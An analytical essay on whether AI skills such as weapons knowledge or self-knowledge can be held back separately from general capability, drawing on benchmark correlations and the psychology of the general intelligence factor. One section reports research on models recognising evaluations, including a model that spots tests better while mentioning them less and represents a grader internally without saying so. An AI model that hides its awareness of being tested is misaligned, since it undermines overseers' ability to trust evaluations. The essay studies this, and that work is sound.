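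Epoch has since added a way to express a model's strengths and weaknesses as gaps on the index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the organisation keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics, though the mathematics gap is under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

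### The deep world and the contingent world

The *deep* and *contingent* worlds, the two extremes of the earlier two-skill example, also come from Burnham's analysis. In the deep world, a developer can improve only a single shared ability. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because customers want all of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else, resembles the contingent world. Early large language models are closer to the deep world, since they were trained mostly to predict ordinary web text but overtook programs that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

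Although benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, Burnham thinks the second component slightly favours the contingent one. In a purely deep world, Anthropic's concentration on programming agents should also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not.

He does not consider this strong evidence. He gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, because they would have little need for it if general progress supplied every skill. But practice in one industry might also improve a model at everything else, in which case the spending would be compatible with the deep world too.

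Claude's shrinking gap in mathematics is just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have begun to invest in mathematics, or progress in other skills may have improved Claude's mathematics too, which would be spillover. Only someone who knew what Anthropic had changed in training could tell which happened.

A comparison by Ho and colleagues gives weak evidence in the other direction. They estimated the models' capabilities once from benchmarks whose results leading developers advertise and once from benchmarks that none of them advertises. The advertised set gave estimates only 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. If developers had to train each skill separately, we might expect them to put more effort into the skills they advertise. However, the unadvertised benchmarks include tests of programming and computer use, and developers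 were surely training for those skills anyway.

Burnham suggests a better test, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual that was not in the training data and see whether its scores still follow general capability. OPT and XGLM, the old models that had seen hardly any code, come close to such a test, and their programming ability did not follow their general capability. The test is harder to run on frontier models, partly because outsiders do not know what was in the training data. New benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so well-known benchmarks are not a fair sample.

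### Release dates and the correlations between benchmarks

Epoch also justifies its single scale by the correlations between benchmarks. It compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair. It used *rank correlation*, which depends only on the order of the models and not on the distances between them. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that does well on one mathematics test is thus nearly as likely to do well on a coding test as on another mathematics test.

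Figures like these depend heavily on when the models came out. Suppose each generation has three models, and each model beats all models from earlier generations on two tests. Within each generation, the two tests rank the models in opposite orders, so the correlation there is −1. With two generations, the rank correlation across all six models is 0.54. With four generations and twelve models, it is 0.89. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the tests measure nearly the same thing, even though no model in any generation led on both.

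Epoch AI acknowledges in its newsletter that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its results are more likely to disagree with those of other tests. Release date also reflects several influences, including better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that these methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with the same compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year overall.

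Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. He took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, which consists of competition problems) and fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. The first component explained 90% of the variance before he subtracted these trends and 77% afterwards.

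The common dimension therefore doesn't only reflect newer models being better. It could still reflect size, because companies often release a large model and cheaper small ones together, and subtracting the effect of release date doesn't remove the differences between them.

Krakauer's title refers to a change over time, which he found by analysing four of the benchmarks (all except GPQA Diamond) separately in each period:

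| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks that developers all followed much the same recipe until early 2024 and then began to specialise. If so, recent models differ in more than their overall level, which would make decoupling look more feasible. But the samples are very small. Four models can differ in at most three directions, however many abilities they have, and Krakauer says that no significance test is possible for the last period. Wherever he could run parallel analysis, the second component failed it. Saturation might also explain the decline. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and largely accidental, which weakens the test's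 correlation with other tests.

He also concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, which would matter a great deal for side cost. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and the average was −0.24. An average close to this would arise even without any trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five residuals must add up to nearly zero, and five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Residuals on MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and those on GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that harder reasoning and more routine problem-solving differ somewhat.

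### Four capabilities instead of one

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) tests directly whether one dimension is enough to describe frontier models, and whether benchmarks of economically valuable work measure something separate. It uses release date in place of model size, which is mostly unpublished. It combines factor analysis with a test that leaves out one benchmark at a time and tries to predict it. The two methods lead to different answers, so whether a skill counts as separate depends partly on the choice of method.

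In 2026, researchers also built a version of Epoch's index with four capabilities per model, because they wanted to include humans and one number could not describe both humans and models. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. Each benchmark has four positive weights, one for each capability. The researchers named the capabilities after the benchmarks that depend most on them: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests.

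The four-axis version predicted omitted scores much better than a single axis did, which is fairly good evidence that one number leaves out something real. It is less certain what the four axes are. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. To get a stable set, the researchers had to assume an order among groups of humans, such as experts doing at least as well as generalists, and to expect each release in a model family to improve on the one before. The data can override the second assumption, but when scores are scarce, it pushes the estimates towards steady improvement. This is a problem for studying decoupling, because a developer may be deliberately holding some of those skills back.

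Their formula also adds the weighted capabilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. They tried a version in which a task needs all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. That version may be more realistic for some dangerous tasks, in which case a developer could stop a model from doing such a task by removing one necessary skill.

### Distances without a natural unit

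Gaps on the index can be roughly converted into time. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on the published index. The frontier gained 0.55 original units a year, which is therefore roughly 13 to 16 index points a year. By this estimate, a one-point gap in mathematics is a lag of a little under a month, and a developer who kept a target capability 15 points below the general index would have delayed it by about a year.

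In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that distances on such scales have no real size. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis replies that this is true only because Epoch chose the logistic curve. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes about the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the second gain is less than a third of the first. The two shapes fitted the data almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the right distances cannot be determined from the scores.

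The choice of measure can make an even larger difference. METR estimated the time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, as Lewis points out, but it was an ordinary step on a logarithmic scale.

Lewis also worries that what the index measures changes over time, because people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason at length. Lewis suggests that this may have tilted the scale towards the new models' strengths, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Such a tilt would also distort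 the measured delay of a withheld skill. If the index came to depend more on coding, a model strong at coding would rise on it, and the gap to its withheld skill would widen even if that skill had not changed.

Lewis's objection mostly doesn't affect the order of the models, which is enough to measure a delay in calendar time. Suppose ordinary models first reach 50% on a fixed test of the target capability in January 2027, and models from a developer that withholds it first reach 50% in January 2029. The delay is two years no matter how the vertical axis is stretched. But claims that the skill is 15 points behind or that the gap is growing depend on the choice of curve, as do forecasts of its arrival made by extending a straight line on the index.

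## Whether tests of dangerous skills and self-knowledge follow general capability

Studies of ordinary benchmarks don't settle whether weapons knowledge, or a model's knowledge of its own situation, rises with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a wide range of safety tests, including tests of hazardous knowledge, follow general capability. They suspected that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, because more capable models score higher on many safety tests.

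### Hazardous knowledge in 26 chat models

Ren and colleagues took models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and a set of medical questions. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component explained 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 *chat models*, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. A model's *capabilities score* is the sum of its rescaled scores, weighted according to that component. The chat version of Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and that of Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

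They then computed the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety test. Because they had arranged every test so that a higher score meant a safer model, the hazardous-knowledge questions from the WMDP benchmark had strongly negative correlations. The table reverses the sign for WMDP so that a higher score means more knowledge.

| Test | A higher score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
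|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | More hazardous knowledge | 0.88 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | More hazardous knowledge | 0.86 |
| WMDP, chemical security | More hazardous knowledge | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts that try to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
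| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of whatever answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The correlations for hazardous knowledge are about as high as those of ordinary benchmarks. The component explains 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks that define it. When all scores have a variance of 1, this share equals the benchmarks' average squared correlation with the component, so their typical correlation is about √0.708, or 0.84. This figure uses ordinary rather than rank correlation, so the comparison is rough. Training compute predicts hazardous knowledge about as well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.91.

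This suggests that weapons knowledge will not lag behind general capability by itself. But, as with ordinary benchmarks, the developers of the models tested had mostly not tried to withhold the subject. Web text and scientific papers contain plenty of biology, so a model that learns more from them will presumably answer more questions about pathogens.

Tests of what a model tends to do gave more varied results than tests of what it knows. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more inclined to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case, and the table supports their warning, since it includes a correlation of −0.67, which is far from zero. However, the capabilities that people want to delay are mostly knowledge and skill, so by default we should expect them to be closely connected with the general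 factor.

### What a model can report about itself

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues created the Situational Awareness Dataset to measure how much models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the dataset tests whether a model can recognise text that it wrote, follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is, and report facts about itself, such as what its training data contained. In one of its seven categories, the model must judge whether each of several short excerpts comes from a test or from ordinary use.

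*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with MMLU, and gives this as a reason to doubt whether the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. This seems a little harsh, because a moderate correlation leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained, and some of that variation may well reflect self-knowledge. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, or describe its own behaviour in phrases it learned during training, without any access to what it is actually like.

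To separate these possibilities, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each school or university subject. The model then estimated those rates, and the researchers correlated its estimates with the real ones.

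Models could barely predict their own behaviour from a description of the situation alone (an average correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact questions raised this to 0.24. But when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their answers predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still (0.35). The models' apparent self-knowledge therefore seems to be knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave.

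The three frontier models in the sample, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were better than the smaller ones at predicting AI assistants in general. Their reports about themselves were no more accurate (the difference of 0.02 was not statistically significant). On this evidence, a model's knowledge of its own particular tendencies does not follow general capability, though nearly all the models were so poor at this that a trend would be hard to see.

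The result also matters for the proposal to leave documents about AI out of the training text. If models predict their own behaviour from what they know about AI assistants, they may have learned much of that from such documents, and leaving the documents out might weaken this ability. The experiment did not include a model trained that way. Blandfort and Pawar did fine-tune models on records of the models' own behaviour, which improved the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed it.

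### Model size and the ability to recognise a test

The ability to tell a test from ordinary use has attracted the most research, partly because it can make the tests less reliable. Researchers often look for it with a *linear probe*. They record the numbers inside a network while it processes pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction, and a new text's position along that direction is its probe score. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test text scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

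Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied such probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using excerpts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They concluded that the AUROC's distance from 0.5 grows as a power law of model size, and that developers could use this to forecast the ability in future models. But they left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with size, reasoning that Qwen models had probably seen test material in training. They also chose the best layer of each network, and larger models have more layers to choose from.

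In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen back and tested more sizes per family on the same kind of excerpts. He also asked the models directly whether each excerpt came from a test, a question that guessing would answer correctly 50% of the time.

| Model | Probe (AUROC) | Direct question (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
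| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

The Qwen scores go up and down, while the Gemma scores fall steadily. Manek checked and found no sign that the models could complete the excerpts from memory, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. With 400 excerpts, a fall from 77% to 51% is far too large to be chance. However, the fall could partly reflect how the larger model interpreted the instruction, since a model that gave the same answer every time would also score 50%.

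In small open models, the ability to recognise these excerpts doesn't rise smoothly with size, even though larger models do better on nearly everything else. A single power law therefore looks doubtful. But short excerpts are a limited test, and stronger models show a more regular pattern when given whole transcripts.

### Recognising tests from one release to the next

In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read complete records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and judged whether each came from a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest release scored highest. For example, the three OpenAI models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release.

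Differences of this size are easy to create by accident. Li and colleagues found that asking every model the same questions, rather than the ones that worked best for each, could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Which model had produced the ordinary records also accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements, because every judge found Claude's conversations more natural than the others. The researchers corrected for both problems, and the rise within each family remained. Anthropic's improvement of 0.13 is harder to interpret because it is between a small older model and a large newer one.

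These figures measure how well models recognise tests, not how often they mention them, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated audit that ran about 3,200 investigations per model. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 did. This broke a recent pattern of increases, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

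The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested an early version of Opus 5, measured the ability more directly. It presented models with real records of use alongside synthetic imitations and asked which were real. The models answered correctly at these rates:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
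| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |

The model that mentioned tests least in the audit was the best at spotting them. When Anthropic examined the network's internal activity, it also found cases in which Opus 5 represented a grader without mentioning one. A developer who tried to delay test recognition and checked only what the model wrote could easily wrongly conclude that the effort was working.

Accuracy mostly rises with general capability, but Opus 5 scores seven points higher than Mythos 5, and Anthropic considers the two comparable on many benchmarks. If the gap is real, something other than general capability improved this skill. That would be encouraging in principle, because a skill that can exceed the level general capability predicts can presumably also fall below it.

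### Before and after fine-tuning

A base model and its fine-tuned versions share most of their training, so comparing them can show whether fine-tuning changes a model's ability to recognize tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, the model went through *supervised fine-tuning* (learning to imitate example answers), then training on preferences between answers, and finally training to reason at length.

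Linear probes could already separate test questions from real conversations in the base models. They did so noticeably better after supervised fine-tuning, and then about equally well at every later stage. The researchers also had another model rate the answers for any sign, however weak, that the model believed it was in a test:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
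| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. For individual prompts, the probe score and the rating were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model tested.

Part of the ability therefore comes from pretraining, so a developer who wanted to prevent it would have to start there. Fine-tuning then strengthens it, but it also makes a model better at many ordinary tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning changes this ability separately from others. A probe may also partly detect style, because real conversations differ from benchmark questions in style as well as purpose.

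How often a model mentions tests is much easier to change. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training.

### How closely the time horizon follows the general factor

The ability to carry out long projects is the candidate for delay with the best numerical link to general capability. The straight line that Ho and colleagues fitted between Epoch's capability scale and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which accounted for 85% of the variation, corresponds to this formula:

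time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on the original scale. The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, alone accounted for 75% of the variation in horizon. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average, even though METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Few models had scores on both, so this result may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the benchmark with the most similar content will be the best predictor.

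With an R² of 0.85, the room a developer has to shorten the horizon separately depends on how widely horizons vary across the sample. Suppose the natural logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 1.6, which corresponds to a factor of five. The typical error is then √0.15 × 1.6, or about 0.62, a factor of nearly 1.9. For GPT-5, one typical error either way would give a range from just over an hour and a half to about five and a half hours. At the frontier's usual pace, an error of that size is a lead or lag of nearly four months.

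Differences in the models' release dates also inflate this correlation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* lists METR's time horizon and FrontierMath as measures on which current models do differ.

### From a correlation to a residual

A correlation describes a whole group of models, while a residual belongs to one model. For a developer who wants to hold back a skill, the residual matters more. Take scores with a variance of 1 and write the target capability as

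target = r × g + e

where g is general capability, also with a variance of 1, r is the correlation between them, and e is the residual. Customers pay for g, so the developer will not lower it. That leaves e. For the biosecurity questions, r is about 0.88, so g accounts for 77% of the variance and the residual has a standard deviation of a little under half.

If the developer's next model is one standard deviation more capable, its biosecurity score will rise by 0.88 without intervention. To keep the score unchanged, the developer has to lower e by 0.88, which is nearly twice the residual's standard deviation. After a second such advance, e would have to be nearly four standard deviations below normal. With a correlation of 0.5, each advance would require a shift of only about 0.6 residual standard deviations. A model that is held back on one skill therefore becomes more unusual with every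 generation, and more so when the skill closely follows the general factor.

A capable model that does badly on biosecurity would be unusual but possible, and a high correlation can easily hide one. Suppose 26 models rank in the same order on general capability and biosecurity, giving a rank correlation of 1. If the most capable model then came last on biosecurity and the other 25 kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.78. If a mid-ranked model came last instead, it would be 0.95. A table of correlations like the one from Ren and colleagues could therefore include a model in which decoupling had completely succeeded, and a reader would have to look at the individual scores to find it.

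A low correlation with general capability also doesn't show that a skill is easy to control. Suppose the residual on some test has a standard deviation of 5 points. If differences in general capability contribute a standard deviation of 15 points to the models' scores, the correlation is 15/√(15² + 5²), or 0.95. Among closely matched frontier models, where general capability contributes only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though the residuals are the same size and developers have no more control over them.

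Measurement error, which nobody controls, also contributes to a residual. Li and colleagues found that badly chosen questions caused a loss of up to 0.08, which would appear as a residual even though the model had not changed. Before crediting a developer with holding back a skill, we would want to see the gap on several tests that measure the skill in different ways.

Ren and colleagues give an example of a general score that almost hides a real property, calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasts, combines calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across the chat models was 0.96. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20. That error was 11.5% larger on average in chat models than in base models, so fine-tuning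 had apparently changed calibration, probably unintentionally, in a way that had little to do with accuracy.

The residuals of ordinary models also don't limit what deliberate withholding could achieve. If skills depend on separate budgets, as in the earlier two-skill example, withholding one could produce a residual far outside the range in the data behind these correlations.

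## What the general factor in human intelligence says about losing one skill

Psychologists have argued about what a general factor means since Spearman (1904) reported, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which he thought of as "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Psychologists also have evidence that studies of ordinary language models lack, because brain injuries sometimes take away one ability and leave the rest.

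Later researchers have found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests. Krakauer writes that the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in humans, which is less than most studies of language models have found. He also distinguishes *psychometric g*, the well-established statistical summary, from *psychological g*, a capacity inside people that causes their scores to rise and fall together. Researchers have suggested mental speed, working memory and brain size, among other things, but have not agreed on a single cause.

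### Spearman's proof and Thomson's dice

Spearman had a stronger argument for psychological g than the positive correlations alone. Suppose tests have nothing in common except g, and test A correlates with g at 0.9, B at 0.8, C at 0.6 and D at 0.5. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with g. A and B correlate with C at 0.54 and 0.48, and with D at 0.45 and 0.40. The ratio of A's correlation to B's is 1.125 in both cases, and it would be the same for any other test. Psychologists called a table with this property a *hierarchy*. Spearman argued that abilities shared by only some of the tests would instead produce separate blocks of high correlations, so a hierarchy proved that g exists.

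Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that this proof fails if the partly shared abilities overlap. He used dice to avoid arguments about psychology. Each "test" was the total of a particular set of dice, and some dice counted towards more than one test. The correlation between two tests is then

r = shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second test)

Two tests with 20 and 21 dice, five of them shared, correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

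Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. The resulting correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a perfect hierarchy with a general factor. He estimated that it would take a sample of more than 1,000 people to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if 36 boys had each taken the ten tests, and applied Spearman's criterion. They got 1.04, and a result near 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor.

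Thomson admitted that the arrangement of the dice was not random. He replied that many other arrangements would pass too, so passing could not show that g existed. He left the existence of g "an entirely open question" and did not claim it was a fiction. The earlier example of two skills is ambiguous in the same way, because either a shared ability or separate budgets could produce the same scores.

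This difference matters to someone who wants to remove a skill. Removing dice that all ten tests share lowers every score, whereas removing any one die in Thomson's arrangement lowers at most five of the ten.

### How much of one skill is free to remove

Thomson later developed the dice example into a theory of the mind, now called *sampling theory*. It holds that every test draws on many small, independent mental elements, and that two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. We can use the theory to estimate roughly how much losing one skill would weaken others. The illustrative calculation below is not Thomson's.

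Suppose each test uses a random fraction p of a large number of elements, and a person's score is the sum of the elements used. With 1,000 elements and p = 0.5, each test uses about 500, and any two tests share about 250. By Thomson's formula, they correlate at 250/√(500 × 500), or 0.5. More generally, two tests share p² of all the elements, so their correlation is p²/√(p × p) = p.

A share 1 − p of one test's elements is therefore free, in the sense that removing them doesn't affect the other test. But a developer has many skills to protect, and an element is free only if none of the other tests uses it. With k other tests, the free share is (1 − p)^k:

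| Correlation between tests (p) | One other test | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 49% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | almost none |

For comparison, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight language model benchmarks. On these assumptions, a developer could remove almost no skill without weakening others.

Some loss in other skills may be acceptable. At p = 0.5, removing all 500 elements of the target skill would also remove half the elements of every other skill. Removing 250 of them at random would remove a quarter. If the developer could identify the 250 elements that the five other tests use least, and removed only those, the loss would still be about 16%.

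All these figures are based on tests that overlap at random. Suppose instead that every test uses the same core of 250 elements plus 250 of its own. Any two tests still share half their elements and correlate at 0.5, but now half of each test's elements can be removed without affecting the others, however many tests there are. This is Spearman's arrangement, with the core as g. So a general factor can leave more to remove without harming other skills than random overlap does, but removing more than that half damages all of them.

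Real skills are probably clustered. Suppose that a virology test shares 80% of its elements with a biology test and 10% with each of five tests on unrelated subjects, and that these overlaps are otherwise random. If the developer protects only the five unrelated subjects, it can remove 0.9^5, or 59%, of virology's elements without affecting them. Protecting biology too reduces this to 0.2 × 0.59, or about 12%. Most of the harm to other subjects from removing virology would therefore be to biology.

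### Abilities that help one another grow

Correlations can also arise without any shared elements. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that separate abilities help one another to develop, which they called *mutualism*. A better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They borrowed their equation from biologists' models of species that benefit one another:

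growth of x(i) = a(i) × x(i) × [K(i) − x(i) + Σ M(i,j) × x(j)] / K(i)

Here x(i) is the current level of ability i, a(i) is how quickly it grows, and K(i) is the level it would reach alone. M(i,j) is the amount of help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when the part in square brackets reaches zero, so that

x(i) = K(i) + Σ M(i,j) × x(j)

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the innate limit for each ability, K, independently and set every M, the strength with which one ability helps another grow, to 0.05. The abilities ended up correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. When they removed all the mutual help and made the limits correlate at 0.5, they got nearly the same result.

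We can use their equation to see what withholding one ability would do. The average K in their simulation was 3, so a typical ability settles where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12. The other two rows below come from solving the same equation after a change to one ability (again an illustration, not a result from the paper):

| | Target ability | Each of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 12 | 12 |
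| Target's own K cut to almost zero | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Target prevented from developing at all | 0 | 10 |

Cutting one ability's own resources hardly affects the others, but spillover from them still brings it to 71% of its normal level. Keeping it at zero lowers every other ability by 17%. If a model's skills develop through mutualism, a developer who withholds a subject might do little harm to the other skills but find that the model keeps much of the withheld one. Insisting on complete removal would do more harm to the rest.

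These figures also change when the abilities are clustered. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four groups and set M to 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. The scores then showed four group factors with a general factor above them, much like scores on real intelligence tests. By the same equation, preventing one ability from developing would lower the other three in its group by about 11% and the remaining twelve by about 4%.

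### Differences between people and the structure of one mind

All these explanations describe what might happen inside a person, but the correlations come from comparing different people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that comparing people doesn't reveal how any one of them works. According to them, the statistics support the claim that a less intelligent person would have scored lower than Einstein, but don't show that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, or that g is something inside him that produces his answers. Two people with the same g may solve the same puzzle in different ways, or fail it for different reasons.

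The structure found by comparing people can differ greatly from the structure within each person. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave simulated people different mental structures, some with one factor, some with two and so on. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted the whole population extremely well.

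In 2004, Molenaar set out when we can safely infer the structure within one person from the structure across people, or the reverse. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) explains his condition, *ergodicity*. The same process has to govern everyone, and its statistical properties must not change over time. Particles in a gas come close to this, but people rarely do. Typing shows how the inference can fail. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are better at typing, but any one typist makes more mistakes when forced to go faster.

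*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) compared how test scores vary together across people with how they vary together within one person. In the study, 101 young adults took nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 days each, over roughly six months. The scores that rose and fell together from day to day differed from person to person, and g was much less prominent within people than between them. So a strong general factor across people need not appear within each of them. Daily ups and downs partly reflect motivation and practice, though, so the study doesn't show what would happen if someone lost an ability.

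Comparisons between people are still useful. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that most of the evidence that smoking causes cancer comes from such comparisons. Correlations can rule out some theories about what is inside a person, even if several others remain.

### What people lose after brain injury

An injury changes one brain, so it comes closer to the experiment we want to do. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments. Van der Maas and colleagues report that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck used this as an objection to sampling theory. If every task draws on elements from all over the mind, damage should make people somewhat worse at everything.

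The objection holds if skills share elements at random. In the calculation with p = 0.5, a person who lost all the elements of one skill would lose half of every other skill. But if the elements are clustered, the objection fails, because an injury could destroy one cluster and leave the others mostly intact. Selective losses are therefore good evidence that human abilities have some structure, and that a person can lose one of them even when the population shows a general factor.

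Jensen and Eysenck also object that some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating one backwards. The similarity of two tasks is apparently not a reliable guide to how many elements they share. This objection is harder for a clustered version of sampling theory to answer. The theory still has defenders, including Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

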